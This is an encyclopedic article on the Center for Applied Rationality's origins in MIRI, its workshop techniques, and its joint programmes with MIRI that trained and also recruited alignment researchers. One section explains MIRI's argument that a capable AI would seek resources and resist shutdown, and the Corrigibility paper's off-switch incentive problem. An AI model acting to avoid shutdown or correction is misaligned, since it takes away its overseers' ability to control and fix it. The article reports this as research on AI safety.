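# The Center for Applied Rationality, MIRI and recruiting for AI alignment

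## CFAR, MIRI and the idea of training rationality

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) is a nonprofit organisation in Berkeley, California, that teaches techniques for reasoning and decision-making at residential workshops. Julia Galef, Anna Salamon, Michael Smith and Andrew Critch founded it in 2012 as an offshoot of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that studies the dangers of advanced AI. In December 2016 CFAR announced that it would concentrate on people working on AI safety. It ran workshops until early 2020 and resumed them in November 2025 in a revised form. Since September 2025 its staff have asked people to write "a Center for Applied Rationality" where convenient, saying they do not want to look like the one canonical centre.

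The link between the two organisations was based on the idea that people can practise clear thinking much as they practise a sport, and that those who do will make better progress on AI alignment. Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their makers intend.

### MIRI and agent foundations

MIRI is twelve years older than CFAR. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, at first to speed up the arrival of machine intelligence. He then came to think that a future system might far surpass human intelligence and endanger people. In 2005 the institute began operating in Silicon Valley, and its staff started working on that danger instead. It took its present name in January 2013.

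MIRI's argument that AI is an existential risk (a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects) starts from the premise that a system can be extremely good at planning and engineering and still pursue something no person wants. Developers train a modern system until its behaviour looks right, without specifying its goals directly, so they cannot be sure what it will do in situations the training did not include. Almost any goal also gives a capable system reason to gather resources and prevent its own shutdown. If a system with the wrong goals were much more capable than its makers, they could not correct the error, and people could die as a side effect of its actions. Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, argue this at length in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). MIRI now regards extinction as the default result of further AI development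 and campaigns for an international halt. Many AI researchers reject that conclusion, disputing above all how likely training is to produce dangerous goals and whether developers would be unable to correct a mistake.

Agent foundations is MIRI's mathematical research on what it is for a system to reason, decide and have goals. One example is *Corrigibility* (2015), a paper by Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong. Suppose an AI system chooses whatever action has the highest expected score, and its makers give it an off switch. The system gains by keeping people away from the switch if continuing its task scores higher than shutdown, and by getting someone to press it if shutdown scores higher. *Corrigibility* looks for a scoring rule that removes both incentives while the system still does its job, but none of its proposals fully succeeds. Such problems have no data set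 or laboratory test, and often no agreed definition, so researchers depend heavily on judgement about which questions make sense. The case for sending these researchers to CFAR later relied on that point.

### LessWrong and the rationalist community

Both organisations belong to the rationalist community, a movement that formed around a few blogs in the late 2000s. Between 2006 and 2009 Yudkowsky wrote the Sequences, a long series of posts on probability, cognitive bias and how to change one's mind. The earliest appeared on the blog Overcoming Bias. In 2009 he started LessWrong, a discussion site that became the movement's main meeting place. His novel-length fan fiction *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (2010–2015) brought in many more readers. In a 2013 LessWrong survey, a quarter of users had found the site through it. Rationalists distinguish epistemic rationality (forming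 true beliefs) from instrumental rationality (acting to reach one's goals). Many of them live in the San Francisco Bay Area, some in shared houses. The community overlaps heavily with effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good with given money and time, and with people who worry about AI.

CFAR's founders wanted exercises, because reading about a bias, as people did in the Sequences, does not obviously cure anyone of it. CFAR said it was searching for simple, concrete techniques that would apply to anyone's problems and "(hopefully)" lead to clearer thinking, better decisions and better follow-through. The result is called "applied rationality". Duncan Sabien, who once directed CFAR's curriculum, explains the term in *Participant Handbook* (2021), the reference book that CFAR gave its guests. He uses the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between System 1,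 which is fast, automatic and wordless and supplies hunches and reflexes, and System 2, which is slow, effortful and verbal. The classes try to get the two systems to exchange information, on the grounds that each has some that the other lacks, and Sabien rejects the idea that rationality means silencing System 1.

### A mainline workshop

CFAR's standard course, the mainline workshop, lasts four and a half days, from Wednesday evening to Sunday night or Monday morning. About 25 guests attend, along with around a dozen staff and volunteers. Most people stay in one large house and share bedrooms. From 2012 to 2020 the workshop cost $3,900 (roughly $5,500 in 2025 dollars, adjusted from 2012), and CFAR offered refunds to guests who decided afterwards that it had not been worth it.

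*My experience of the 2025 CFAR Workshop* remarks on how little people had written online about what happens there, but CFAR's posts and handbook give the outline of a day. Guests attend a series of small classes. An instructor explains a technique, and the guests then pair off and try it on something from their own lives, often an item from the "bugs list" of annoyances and obstacles that they draw up for the purpose. Conversation continues through meals and late into the evening, and some sessions consist of very short presentations called lightning talks. Staff also supplied digital flashcards with names and faces to help guests get to know one another quickly.

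Sabien's handbook covers thirteen core classes and as many shorter "flash" classes. The first is often Units of Exchange, which applies basic economics to private life by having participants consider what they trade away when they skip sleep to work or buy the cheaper microwave. Early practice uses small problems, just as a weightlifter begins with an empty bar. Larger problems are addressed through Hamming questions, named after the mathematician Richard Hamming, who used to ask colleagues at Bell Laboratories what the most important problems in their field were and why they were not working on them. In Sabien's version, participants ask themselves what the most important problem is and what keeps them from working on it. The question is not tied to any particular cause, but a participant who already believed that AI might kill everyone would have found it easy to answer.

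CFAR says it ran about sixty retreats of four days or longer between 2012 and 2020. In December 2025 it put total attendance at its programmes of four and a half days or more at about 1,900. That total counts repeat attendees each time they came, so the number of individuals is lower. Divided among sixty retreats, it averages about 32 guests each, which is more than a mainline workshop holds. Either some events were larger or the total includes later ones, such as four free workshops in the Czech Republic in 2022.

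### Three techniques

A trigger-action plan, or TAP, ties a small action to an event that will happen anyway. Sabien gives four steps: choose a goal, find a trigger, choose an action to follow it, and mentally rehearse the connection. His example is a person who wants more exercise but heads straight for the lift at the office each morning. The trigger is the feel of the cold metal door handle, which is hard to miss, whereas "when I go inside" is too vague to notice reliably. The action is to look over at the stairs. This takes no willpower, though climbing them may, and it interrupts the habit while the person can still choose the stairs. Sabien recommends ten complete mental run-throughs for each new plan, with eyes closed, and no more than one or two new plans at a time.

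This technique has the firmest research behind it of the three. Psychologists have studied such plans since the 1990s under the name Peter Gollwitzer gave them, implementation intentions. In a meta-analysis of 94 studies with 8,461 participants, Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran (2006) found an average effect of 0.65 standard deviations. If results follow a bell curve, the average person with a plan did better than about 74 per cent of the people without one. In the 34 studies of personal or health goals, the effect was 0.59. These are good results for an intervention that takes a minute, but they measure whether people carry out what they have already decided to do, not whether the goal was sensible or whether a person's beliefs about the world are true.

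"Inner simulator" is CFAR's name for the part of the mind that expects things without reasoning about them, as when someone catches a falling pen or can tell that a friend is upset from the way she enters a room. The technique is to ask it questions deliberately. For example, someone can picture a laptop balanced on the edge of a table in a busy office and watch what happens next, or imagine having bought food for twenty-five guests, picture seventy at the door, and notice how surprised they feel. The quality of the answers depends on the quality of the picture, so the class teaches people to replace a vague statement ("every little thing turns into a fight") with a particular case.

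CFAR mainly uses the inner simulator in a planning routine called Murphyjitsu, named after Murphy's law that whatever can go wrong will. For example, a person might intend to apply to a school next autumn and plan to start by spending half an hour on the school's website one evening.

1. She states the goal and lays out the plan in steps concrete enough to visualise.
2. She imagines that months have passed and nothing has come of it, and asks herself how shocked she is. If the failure would astonish her, the plan is sound and she stops here.
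3. If she is not shocked, she asks what happened. The explanation comes easily: she got home late, tired and hungry, and watched television.
4. She changes the plan to remove that cause, perhaps with a trigger-action plan that fires on the squeak of her bedroom chair.
5. She imagines failure again, and repeats the process until it really would surprise her.

Murphyjitsu is unusual in that the planner assumes her plan has failed and then explains why. The handbook cites a study by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989), in which people who imagined that an outcome had already occurred thought of more plausible routes to it than people who considered that it might occur. Asking directly for the worst case seems to work badly. In another experiment, 37 psychology students estimated how long their theses would take if everything went as poorly as it could. Their average estimate was 48.6 days,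 but they took an average of 55.5. Sabien claims only anecdotal support for Murphyjitsu as a whole, and no formal research. He also warns that the inner simulator is insensitive to large numbers, so people will give about the same to save 8,000 birds as to save 800,000. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to use it on questions about the whole of humanity, or about a technology nobody has experience with.

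Goal factoring is a method for choosing between two options that each have some appeal. *Goal Factoring* gives the example of a Friday evening when a friend has urged you to come to a party, but you have leftovers in the fridge and a film you have been meaning to watch. Most people would weigh the two evenings against each other and pick one. A person who factors the choice first lists what each option is for. The party might offer a chance to see people and would avoid offending the friend, while the evening at home offers rest, food and the film. The person then looks for other ways to get each of those things separately. A phone call and an invitation to lunch on Sunday might achieve everything the party would have, and leave the evening free. Finally, the person imagines the new arrangement and notices any reluctance, which usually means that something is missing from the list, such as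 the hope of meeting someone in particular at the party. CFAR's staff derived the method from the general principle that one can understand a thing through its parts, not from psychological research, and they rate it "anecdotally strong".

CFAR also spread double crux, a method for disagreements between two people, which its staff connected more closely with AI research. The handbook's preface compares learning rationality from the book to learning tennis by reading about how to swing a racket. It describes the workshop more as a space for people to reflect on how they do things and compare notes than as a way to master set techniques.

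### Jennifer Kahn's report

The best-known outside account of a workshop is "The Happiness Code", by the journalist Jennifer Kahn, published in *The New York Times Magazine* in January 2016. Kahn attended a workshop, found the techniques useful and changed some of her own habits with them, but she disliked the groupthink, the jargon and the lack of privacy. Rationalists took the article well. The person who opened a LessWrong thread about it called it "mostly quite positive", apart from some eye-rolling at the connection with Yudkowsky and MIRI and at people who took cryonics and polyamory seriously. One reply complained that quotations in the article dated from 2001 or earlier. The article describes one guest's experience of one workshop, and her improved habits are what one would expect from the research on trigger-action plans.

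Her complaints concern features that CFAR chose on purpose. Salamon favours the live-in format because, as she wrote for CFAR in 2025, much of human thinking is social, and people let themselves think in a certain way when those around them are willing to do the same. She counts the friendships that guests made as part of the training. A guest who lives among people encouraging one another to reconsider their careers and beliefs can drop assumptions she has never examined, but she can also pick up new ones, particularly where the hosts already agree on something important. Salamon has written for CFAR that in those years she was frightened about AI all the time and went to the workshops partly to make progress on it.

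## How CFAR grew out of MIRI, 2008–2012

The plan to recruit people for AI research by teaching rationality is older than LessWrong. On 30 April 2003 Yudkowsky posted an update about MIRI to SL4, a mailing list on superintelligent AI and other far-reaching technologies. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* on the website Timelines, he wrote that the institute needed an executive director and "extremely bright programmers", and he hoped to attract the programmers with a book on the theory and practice of rationality. The Sequences, which he started three years later, presumably grew out of that plan.

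Yudkowsky thought that donors needed the lessons too. He argued that a charity for AI research could not compete with one for sick kittens unless its audience had learned about errors such as insensitivity to large numbers. He said that MIRI grew faster and attracted more interesting people after he began explaining the basics. MIRI's review of its work in 2009, which Timelines quotes, describes LessWrong as a key place for recruiting. Many of the institute's visiting fellows, who came for short research stays, had discovered it through the site. These are MIRI's own judgements of its success, but it could easily find out where its recruits had first heard of it.

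Anna Salamon began working at MIRI in 2008. As she recalled for CFAR in 2025, about twenty people were then doing perhaps five full-time jobs' worth of work on existential risk from AI. She felt isolated from almost everyone outside that group, because the danger somehow did not register with them. Yudkowsky had also found that people struggled to think clearly about AI risk and often dismissed it, according to Kahn's article, as quoted in Timelines' *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*. In 2011 Salamon volunteered to work out how to overcome this difficulty.

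This was a problem of persuasion as well as teaching. The task seems to have been based on the assumption that people who reasoned better would take AI risk more seriously. That may be true, but it hardly accounts for people who reason well and still find MIRI's argument weak.

### The 2011 minicamp and boot camp

MIRI tried teaching in person that summer with a "Mini-camp on Rationality, Awesomeness, and Existential Risk", held in Berkeley from 28 May to 4 June 2011. The instructors were Salamon, Divia Melwani and Luke Muehlhauser, who had started at MIRI as an intern in April. The camp came about partly by luck, because the premises MIRI had rented for a longer course came with a free week at the beginning. MIRI covered tuition, food and shared rooms, so most participants paid only for their travel. It received 112 applications for just over twenty places.

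The organisers planned sixteen three-hour sessions. Eight were on rationality, with exercises in rough numerical estimation and in everyday uses of Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. Five were on "social effectiveness", which included body language and fashion. The other three were on AI and other existential risks. Guests could also book individual meetings about their careers, starting a local LessWrong group, or joining research on existential risk.

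Existential risk took up only nine of the 48 planned hours, but it was MIRI's reason for funding the whole camp. The organisers said openly that to reduce existential risk they needed more rational and effective people who could train to do the research, fund it, or use their influence in other ways. One LessWrong reader was uncomfortable with the idea of holding a programme to increase donations. A guest who had suspected MIRI of being a little like a religion came home reassured, and wrote that the camp had not been a push for funds and had, if anything, put too little emphasis on AI.

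The longer course was the Rationality Boot Camp, which MIRI limited to ten participants. Louie Helm (2011), MIRI's director of development, wrote in a list of the institute's accomplishments for the year that the camp lasted ten weeks. Timelines puts the start in mid-June, but it was probably a few days earlier, because on Sunday 12 June the participant John Faben described sessions from the previous Wednesday, Thursday and Friday in *The first four days* (2011). He warned readers that he had probably already edited his memories to fit the story in his head.

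Running a school for much of a summer was a large commitment for MIRI. Notes from a February 2011 conversation with its staff, kept on the website of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (2011), put MIRI's expenses at around $500,000 a year and list four full-time employees, including Salamon and Yudkowsky.

### From the Feynman Foundation to CFAR

CFAR's articles of incorporation are dated 18 July 2011, while the boot camp was still going on, and give its name as the Feynman Foundation. Timelines gives 26 July as the date they were approved. MIRI published its *Strategic Plan* (2011) a month later, on 26 August. The plan proposed to "encourage a new organization" to offer instruction like that of the two camps, though a company for that purpose had already been incorporated.

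Timelines also gives 26 July 2011 as the date the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) approved the foundation as a tax-exempt charity. That is hard to reconcile with MIRI's July 2012 newsletter, in which Helm wrote that CFAR had "recently" received this status. The IRS often makes an exemption effective from the date of incorporation, so it may have granted the exemption in 2012 and made it effective from July 2011.

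For most of the following year the project had only working names. Muehlhauser, who became MIRI's executive director in November 2011, called it "Rationality Org" in the first of his monthly progress reports, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, December 2011* (2012). Salamon and Yudkowsky had drawn up most of the plans with some help from Muehlhauser, and the team had spent even more time writing lessons and testing them on different groups.

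In MIRI's *Progress Report, January 2012*, the name had become "Rationality Group", and Salamon was leading the group from inside MIRI. That month the team took on one person for a trial and approached dozens of other candidates. According to MIRI's *Progress Report, February 2012*, Salamon and Yudkowsky were leading the work together. The team tested its lessons on small groups every week and revised them in response to feedback. It completed a sample lesson on sunk costs, which are money or effort already spent that a person should ignore when deciding what to do next.

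In March the group hired Julia Galef and Michael Smith, who were not on MIRI's staff, as contractors to help launch the organisation. MIRI's report for that month also mentions prizes for suggesting good exercises. The first two skills on offer were "Be Specific" and "Check Consequentialism", the habit of asking whether an action will have the results one wants.

MIRI announced the final name, the Center for Applied Rationality, on 8 May 2012 in its *Progress Report, April 2012*. The first of three summer minicamps began three days later. MIRI's *Progress Report, May 2012* lists that camp among the institute's own activities and says it "surpassed our expectations". The corporation formally changed its name from Feynman Foundation on 10 July. CFAR's website opened at about the same time, though Helm still described the separation as due later in the year. MIRI did not call CFAR "now-separate"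 until its *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012).

CFAR's *Official Records* page gives 2012 as the founding year. The corporation and the first courses date from 2011, but the project got its name, team and independence in 2012. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Center for Applied Rationality*, which cites CFAR's website, lists four founders, including Smith under his later first name, Valentine. It does not include Yudkowsky, though he had helped plan the organisation and write its lessons.

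The advertising changed as well. In 2011 MIRI offered to help people apply rationality to their lives, their goals and "existential risk reduction". Salamon's *Minicamps on Rationality and Awesomeness* (2012), which announced the 2012 courses, used almost the same sentence but replaced the last item with "the making of a better world" and dropped existential risk from the title.

### The case for a separate organisation

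MIRI wanted to concentrate on research. The *Strategic Plan* stated that handing rationality training to another organisation would let MIRI focus on "Friendly AI", its term at the time for advanced AI with stable, beneficial goals. Muehlhauser also wrote in the December 2011 report that doing both AI research and rationality education had produced "branding confusion". He did not elaborate, but a person who wanted to make better decisions might have no interest in superintelligent machines, and a mathematician might hesitate to join an institute that also taught body language.

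Staff time was probably a consideration too. MIRI had seven staff in late 2011, and two of them, Salamon and Yudkowsky, were writing a curriculum. One LessWrong reader speculated that rationality training could become self-supporting in every major city, and would then crowd out the rest of MIRI's work unless the institute kept the two separate.

Another reader, in the discussion under *Singularity Institute Strategic Plan 2011*, doubted that focus was the whole explanation, because MIRI was keeping the Singularity Summit, its annual conference on future technology. The plan suggests that MIRI kept the conference because it drew about 1,000 people and was starting to make a profit. MIRI sold it to Singularity University in December 2012. Muehlhauser presented the sale and CFAR's independence as parts of one change. He wrote in that month's newsletter that MIRI had mostly been building a movement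 for twelve years, and that it now had enough supporters to hire researchers from among them if it could afford to. He promised that MIRI would spend a much larger share of its funds on research in 2013. MIRI's actions that year support its claim that it wanted to specialise.

Yet MIRI also expected the new organisation to help with AI risk. The *Strategic Plan* calls the rationality community "a critical source of funding and talent", and says more critical thinkers are needed for recruiting, carrying out projects and raising money. In the December 2011 report, Muehlhauser predicted that the planned organisation would "raise the sanity waterline", a LessWrong phrase for making people in general more reasonable, and also "bring significant funding toward existential risk reduction".

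The mission MIRI publicised for CFAR in July 2012 was much broader. CFAR would turn decades of cognitive science into practical techniques and teach them to adults and "exceptional youth". It would use randomised controlled trials to study how rationality affects people's lives. It also hoped to build a community of tens of thousands of students, entrepreneurs, researchers, programmers and philanthropists. The description refers to technological choices that could cause "unprecedented devastation" but does not mention AI.

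MIRI's plan and progress reports were online, so anyone could read that it expected CFAR to bring in money for its cause and a larger pool of recruits. A guest who knew only the published mission would have had no reason to think so. Teaching people to reason well and drawing them towards AI risk can call for different choices about whom to admit, what to teach and whose progress to follow, and the founding documents do not specify which aim should then come first.

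In 2025, Salamon wrote for CFAR that she had a more personal reason for taking up the work, "initially at Eliezer's suggestion". She wanted to provide a community in which people working on AI risk could feel less alienated from their surroundings. This was a benefit to people already in the field, herself included, whereas MIRI's documents of 2011 and 2012 mostly discuss the people whom rationality training would bring in and what they could contribute.

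She made this statement thirteen years after the events, having changed her mind about much of what CFAR did, so it is weaker evidence of what the founders were thinking than documents from the time. It is still believable, because the organisers of the 2011 minicamp had listed "growing community" among the things they hoped guests would do there, and the staff could have wanted company while the institute also wanted recruits. Her account and the earlier plans both start from the needs of people concerned about AI, whereas the public mission starts from the decisions of people in general, so neither matches it very closely.

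### What remained shared

By the end of 2012 CFAR was legally and financially separate from MIRI. It was its own corporation, with its own board, tax exemption and website, and its *Official Records* include separate tax filings for every year from 2012. In December 2012 MIRI told its donors that CFAR would soon hold its own fundraiser. Many of the same people went on to support both organisations, which also shared an office for years.

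The staff overlapped from the start. Salamon worked for MIRI from 2008, led its rationality project in early 2012 and continued it at CFAR, where she succeeded Galef as president in 2016. Yudkowsky helped design and test the lessons CFAR would teach while remaining MIRI's best-known researcher. Critch co-founded CFAR and joined MIRI's research staff some years later. Muehlhauser taught at the 2011 minicamp and was running MIRI within six months.

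Jesse Liptrap, a bioinformatician and long-time donor, is a less familiar example. MIRI began training him as its treasurer in December 2011, so that someone from outside the staff would watch its finances, and he still held the post in July 2012. He later joined CFAR's board. According to the EA Forum entry, the board in May 2022 consisted of Liptrap, Salamon and Michael Blume. Blume had been one of eight donors behind a $115,000 matching fund for MIRI in December 2012. The 2022 membership doesn't prove who sat on the board ten years earlier, but it does show that a separate board could still have directors with ties to MIRI.

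Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fiction was another link. Several of MIRI's larger donors first came across the institute through the story, according to Timelines, and MIRI listed a redesign of the story's website among its work for January 2012. The story's readers were also an obvious audience for CFAR, whose workshops promised practice in the kind of thinking the hero displays.

Both organisations' plans included a summer camp for mathematically gifted teenagers. In its 2011 plan, MIRI proposed a two-week programme for students at the level of the US Mathematical Olympiad if donations grew by $500,000, hoping to find people who could join its research team. In April 2012 several of its staff were developing a shorter camp, SPARC, with Paul Christiano, a MIRI research associate. MIRI said SPARC was connected with the effort to launch CFAR and was a major step towards finding "elite young math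 talent" for MIRI's own research. The first SPARC took place at the University of California, Berkeley, from 6 to 13 August 2012, less than a month after CFAR formally took its name.

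## Programmes that both trained people and recruited them for MIRI

Participants in a mainline workshop paid CFAR to help them with whatever problems they brought. Two other programmes existed partly to find staff for MIRI. CFAR ran the first, the MIRI Summer Fellows Program, in July 2015. The second, AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS), was a series of workshops that CFAR and MIRI ran together from February 2018. The people who taught and advised participants at AIRCS also helped decide which participants MIRI should hire.

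### The summer fellows

The 2015 programme ran from 7 to 26 July. Timelines doesn't give the number of fellows who attended or the number MIRI hired. It only quotes Open Philanthropy's understanding that the programme was "relatively successful at recruiting staff for MIRI". As a funder, Open Philanthropy probably based this view on what the two organisations told it, so the remark is weak evidence.

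According to MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019), over 170 people applied for 30 places on the summer course in 2018, compared with 50 for 20 places the year before. The course lasted two and a half weeks and ended with participants writing up their own analyses of alignment problems, which would have given MIRI's researchers a sample of each person's work. MIRI's summer interns, who were already on trial at the institute, also attended and worked with participants who might follow them there.

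The fellows programme also helped other employers. MIRI's *MSFP 2019 participant application* let applicants choose whether MIRI could give their names and email addresses to Open Philanthropy and the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, when those organisations had vacancies. MIRI promised to share nothing else from the form.

### Recruiting programmers

In 2018 MIRI was trying to add ten research staff by the end of 2019. Its new research involved writing software, and it found people with the necessary skills much easier to hire. In November it told donors that it was now recruiting from a much wider pool of engineers and computer scientists (MIRI, 2018). It had also decided to keep its research private by default, so a programmer thinking of applying could learn little about the job from the outside.

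AIRCS was aimed at these programmers. In September 2018 MIRI described the workshops as invitation-only events for possible future employees with strong engineering backgrounds. They took place at CFAR's house in Bodega Bay, a two-hour drive from Berkeley. Participants paid nothing, and MIRI's *AI Risk for Computer Scientists* page offered free flights from anywhere in the world. MIRI particularly looked for enthusiasts of functional programming, a mathematical style of writing software, because it thought their way of thinking suited the subject.

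CFAR (2019) wrote in its *Progress Report & Future Plans* that the AIRCS workshops were "designed primarily to benefit MIRI's research programs", though they also covered other researchers' approaches. CFAR was spending about a third of its staff time on them, and together with the fellows programme they made up about half of its workshop output in 2018 and 2019. According to a comparison posted under the 2019 announcement *MIRI Summer Fellows Program*, the fellows programme ran once a year for two weeks and included more mathematics, whereas AIRCS lasted five days, took place about every two months and leaned towards computer science.

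### From application to decision

*AIRCS Workshop*, published on LessWrong in January 2020, is the fullest account of the hiring process. Its author, Arthur, was a former postdoctoral researcher in logic and automata theory who was living in France. He applied to MIRI but did not get the job. He had seen a February 2019 Facebook post by Buck Shlegeris, a MIRI researcher who also did recruiting. Shlegeris thought every effective altruist who was a software engineer should apply if they could imagine wanting to work there. Arthur was not, strictly speaking, an effective altruist or a software engineer, but he decided to let MIRI judge.

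He first took an online quiz from Triplebyte, a company that tests programmers for employers, and found it extremely easy. He then had two one-hour calls with a MIRI researcher. In the first, he said he was not convinced that MIRI's work was important, and that an institute funded by donations had a strong incentive to be persuasive whether or not it was right. He expected this to end his application, but it did not. The second call was a technical interview with computer science questions and a short programming exercise.

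MIRI then invited Arthur to an AIRCS workshop and set him a 14-hour programming task over two days. It paid him for the time, and he earned more in two hours than a French doctoral student made in a day. Shlegeris later wrote that Arthur did well on the task. The workshop lasted four days and five nights and had about 20 guests. Half a week after it ended, Shlegeris told him that MIRI had decided not to "move forward with you right now".

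People could also ask to attend by filling in a form, *Apply*, with questions about their background in computer science and AI safety and whether they had come across the rationality community. Some of the guests Arthur met had come out of curiosity, and one was writing a doctoral thesis related to AI safety. A friend of Arthur's with a doctorate in economics had also received an invitation. Some guests could therefore be attending a free retreat while others took part in the same classes and conversations as part of a job application.

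Guests whom MIRI liked often went on to an internship or a job trial. MIRI hosted nine research interns in 2018, for an average of about two and a half months. By May 2019 it was interested in hiring three of them and had made formal offers to two.

Applicants could also be rejected before reaching a workshop. In *I applied for a MIRI job in 2020. Here's what happened next* (2022), Viktoriya, a programmer then living in Russia, describes taking the same kind of quiz in March 2020. Triplebyte told her she had done particularly well, but Shlegeris rejected her the same day and gave her a list of tasks that might reopen her application. She completed one, which she had expected to take about a week. Two months later he wrote that COVID had disrupted hiring and that he had put her on a list of people to contact when it resumed. She says nobody contacted her, and suspects that MIRI no longer needed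 programmers and used the pandemic as an excuse. In the replies, a former employee who had dealt with applications gave a different explanation. He said MIRI kept track of applicants, but he did not think anyone checked for people who had been overlooked. It is not clear from the replies which explanation is right. MIRI had planned ten AIRCS workshops for 2020, but the last ones took place early that year, and in 2023 it had no plans for more.

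### How many people MIRI hired

MIRI and CFAR held eight AIRCS workshops in each of 2018 and 2019. By May 2019, one of the 2018 participants had joined MIRI full-time and four had interned there. MIRI thought that about ten more had good prospects of joining within a year, and several others had gone to other safety organisations. In December 2019, CFAR counted six AIRCS graduates whom MIRI had hired. It also counted 12 who had taken jobs or internships in technical safety research, three of whom had since left. CFAR believed that the workshops had played a real part in nine of those 12 cases.

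If Arthur's figure of about 20 guests was typical, the sixteen workshops had about 320 places, and MIRI's six hires amounted to roughly one for every fifty. The number of individuals was smaller, since some guests came more than once. This was a low yield for events with free flights and accommodation, but six people made a large difference to an institute that was hoping to add ten. MIRI (2019) wrote in that year's fundraising appeal that AIRCS was the usual source of its hires and job trials. In 2018 it spent almost $1 million more than the roughly $2.8 million it had projected, and it listed recruitment first among the uses of the extra money.

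These figures do not show how many of the six would have joined MIRI anyway. For someone like Arthur, who had applied before he was invited, the workshop could change MIRI's opinion of him much more than his willingness to work there. For a guest who came out of curiosity, it might have changed willingness to work at MIRI more than MIRI's opinion of the guest.

### Circling and the staff meeting

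In the discussion under CFAR's 2025 announcement, Eli Tyre, who co-led CFAR's training for new instructors in 2019, wrote that AIRCS recruited for MIRI openly. He was supporting Anna Salamon's statement that she had generally told guests when she was interested in recruiting them, after Duncan Sabien had accused some CFAR staff of having agendas they often did not disclose. Tyre called the workshops "part of an extended interview process" in which staff and guests assessed each other. He said the staff were also, to some extent, introducing guests to the culture of MIRI and the rationalists. He believed that all or most guests had done a technical interview before MIRI invited them.

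Arthur estimated that about a quarter of the content was Circling, a practice in which a group talks about what each person is feeling and noticing at that moment, including their reactions to one another and to the conversation. He took part in two small circles on the first two days and a long one with everybody on the third. One guest asked why a four-day workshop on AI was spending so much time on this. Arthur wondered too, but decided to trust MIRI and wait for the point to become clear.

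Tyre saw a tension between the format and hiring. The staff might spend days in deep personal conversation with a guest, helping with philosophical confusions or inner conflicts, and then decide fairly quickly in a staff meeting that the guest was not good enough. He wrote that this "could feel callous". The staff knew about the tension and discussed it at the time, and he thought they handled it well on the whole. He called it "a very weird environment" by normal professional standards, but knew of no case of staff exploiting or mistreating a guest. He said most guests had a good experience whether or not MIRI hired them, and the rest mostly felt they had wasted their time. He added that he could have missed something and asked anyone who knew otherwise to say so.

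Tyre was in a good position to know what the staff intended and said to each other, but less so to know what guests chose not to say. On the last day the staff asked everyone to fill in a feedback form, which Arthur had to do while still waiting to hear about the internship. He says he included most of his criticisms anyway, but another applicant might have been more careful.

Some guests may also not have understood the purpose as clearly as Tyre remembers. He says the website stated it. The latest version of MIRI's page describes the workshops as "a gathering place for discussion" and does not mention jobs, though MIRI has edited the page since the workshops stopped and may have removed a statement about them. Arthur knew that MIRI wanted to meet him before making a decision, but when he raised the problem with a MIRI staff member, the man told him to think of the workshop as a place to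 socialise and perhaps network, not as a job interview.

### An applicant's reasons to hold back

The instructors asked guests to practise CFAR's techniques on a real problem, either one about AI or one from their own lives. Arthur had no idea how to start on AI, and his biggest personal problem was that he had no salary. The instructor helping him might later have a say in whether he got a salary. He found this "extremely awkward", and it made the workshop hard to enjoy.

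It also changed what he said. Shlegeris gave a talk comparing the computing power of brains and machines, and then asked the guests what was wrong with it. Arthur thought the whole approach was mistaken, because large programs don't work unless somebody has planned them in detail. He gave a narrower objection instead, partly because the larger one was hard to put into words and partly because he did not expect it to help his application. He had come hoping to learn what a programmer at MIRI would actually do, but stopped asking when it began to seem in bad taste. On a walk to the beach, he told Shlegeris that a workshop that was also an interview was hard to navigate and that an early answer would solve the problem, but assured him that he was not asking for one. He admits in the post that this was dishonest, because he expected a rejection and would have preferred to know, but was afraid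 that asking would count against him.

In the replies to *AIRCS Workshop*, Shlegeris confirmed that the decision had depended on the workshop. His best guess beforehand had been that Arthur knew too little about AI safety to be a good fit immediately, but he invited him as a gamble because he thought Arthur was very clever. The workshop persuaded Shlegeris that his guess was right. Arthur replied that it would have helped to know this in advance. Shlegeris agreed that the situation was awkward and wished he knew how to improve it. He mainly tried to be as open as possible with applicants, and he thought he had warned them that the workshop might be uncomfortable. Arthur conceded that he might have forgotten this.

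The post warrants some caution. Arthur wrote much of it after his rejection, which he says probably affected his views, and both Shlegeris and Salamon thought he had misunderstood some of what the staff said. Ben Pace, one of LessWrong's staff, sympathised but suspected that the hiring question troubled Arthur more than it troubled most guests. Pace had often seen people at rationalist and EA gatherings trying to ignore how much a social event might affect their job prospects. Arthur said he appreciated the workshop and did not want the post read as a complaint. Still, nobody disputed the order of events, and Arthur's reasons for holding back do not depend on anyone having behaved badly.

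### Helping and assessing

Telling guests about the recruiting fully solves one problem, which is that a guest might otherwise confide in someone she takes for a teacher and learn later that he had been judging her. A guest who knows that the staff are looking for employees can stay at home, or can come and keep private matters to herself. If Tyre and Salamon are right about how open the staff were, they did not deceive AIRCS guests in this way.

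Disclosure does much less to reduce bias. One participant in the 2025 discussion pointed out that people who declare a conflict of interest are usually no less biased than those who don't, although others trust them more. Salamon agreed that this might be true and said she had not meant that disclosure makes a person neutral. An adviser who hopes to fill a post at MIRI may sincerely conclude that a guest would be happiest working on alignment, and the guest cannot easily tell whether the adviser would have given the same advice without the vacancy.

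An applicant's incentives can even get worse once she knows that the programme is also recruiting. The exercises work best on the problem that matters most to her, and Circling depends on people saying what they feel, but she now has good reason to be guarded in both. She also has reason to be guarded when arguing about AI. CFAR wanted guests to follow the evidence, but some of those at AIRCS could expect one conclusion to improve their chances of a salary. Arthur came to suspect that he had not been given the internship because he had been open about his doubts. He may well be wrong, since MIRI had invited him after hearing those doubts and Shlegeris gave a different reason for the decision. His suspicion could still discourage other applicants from voicing similar doubts.

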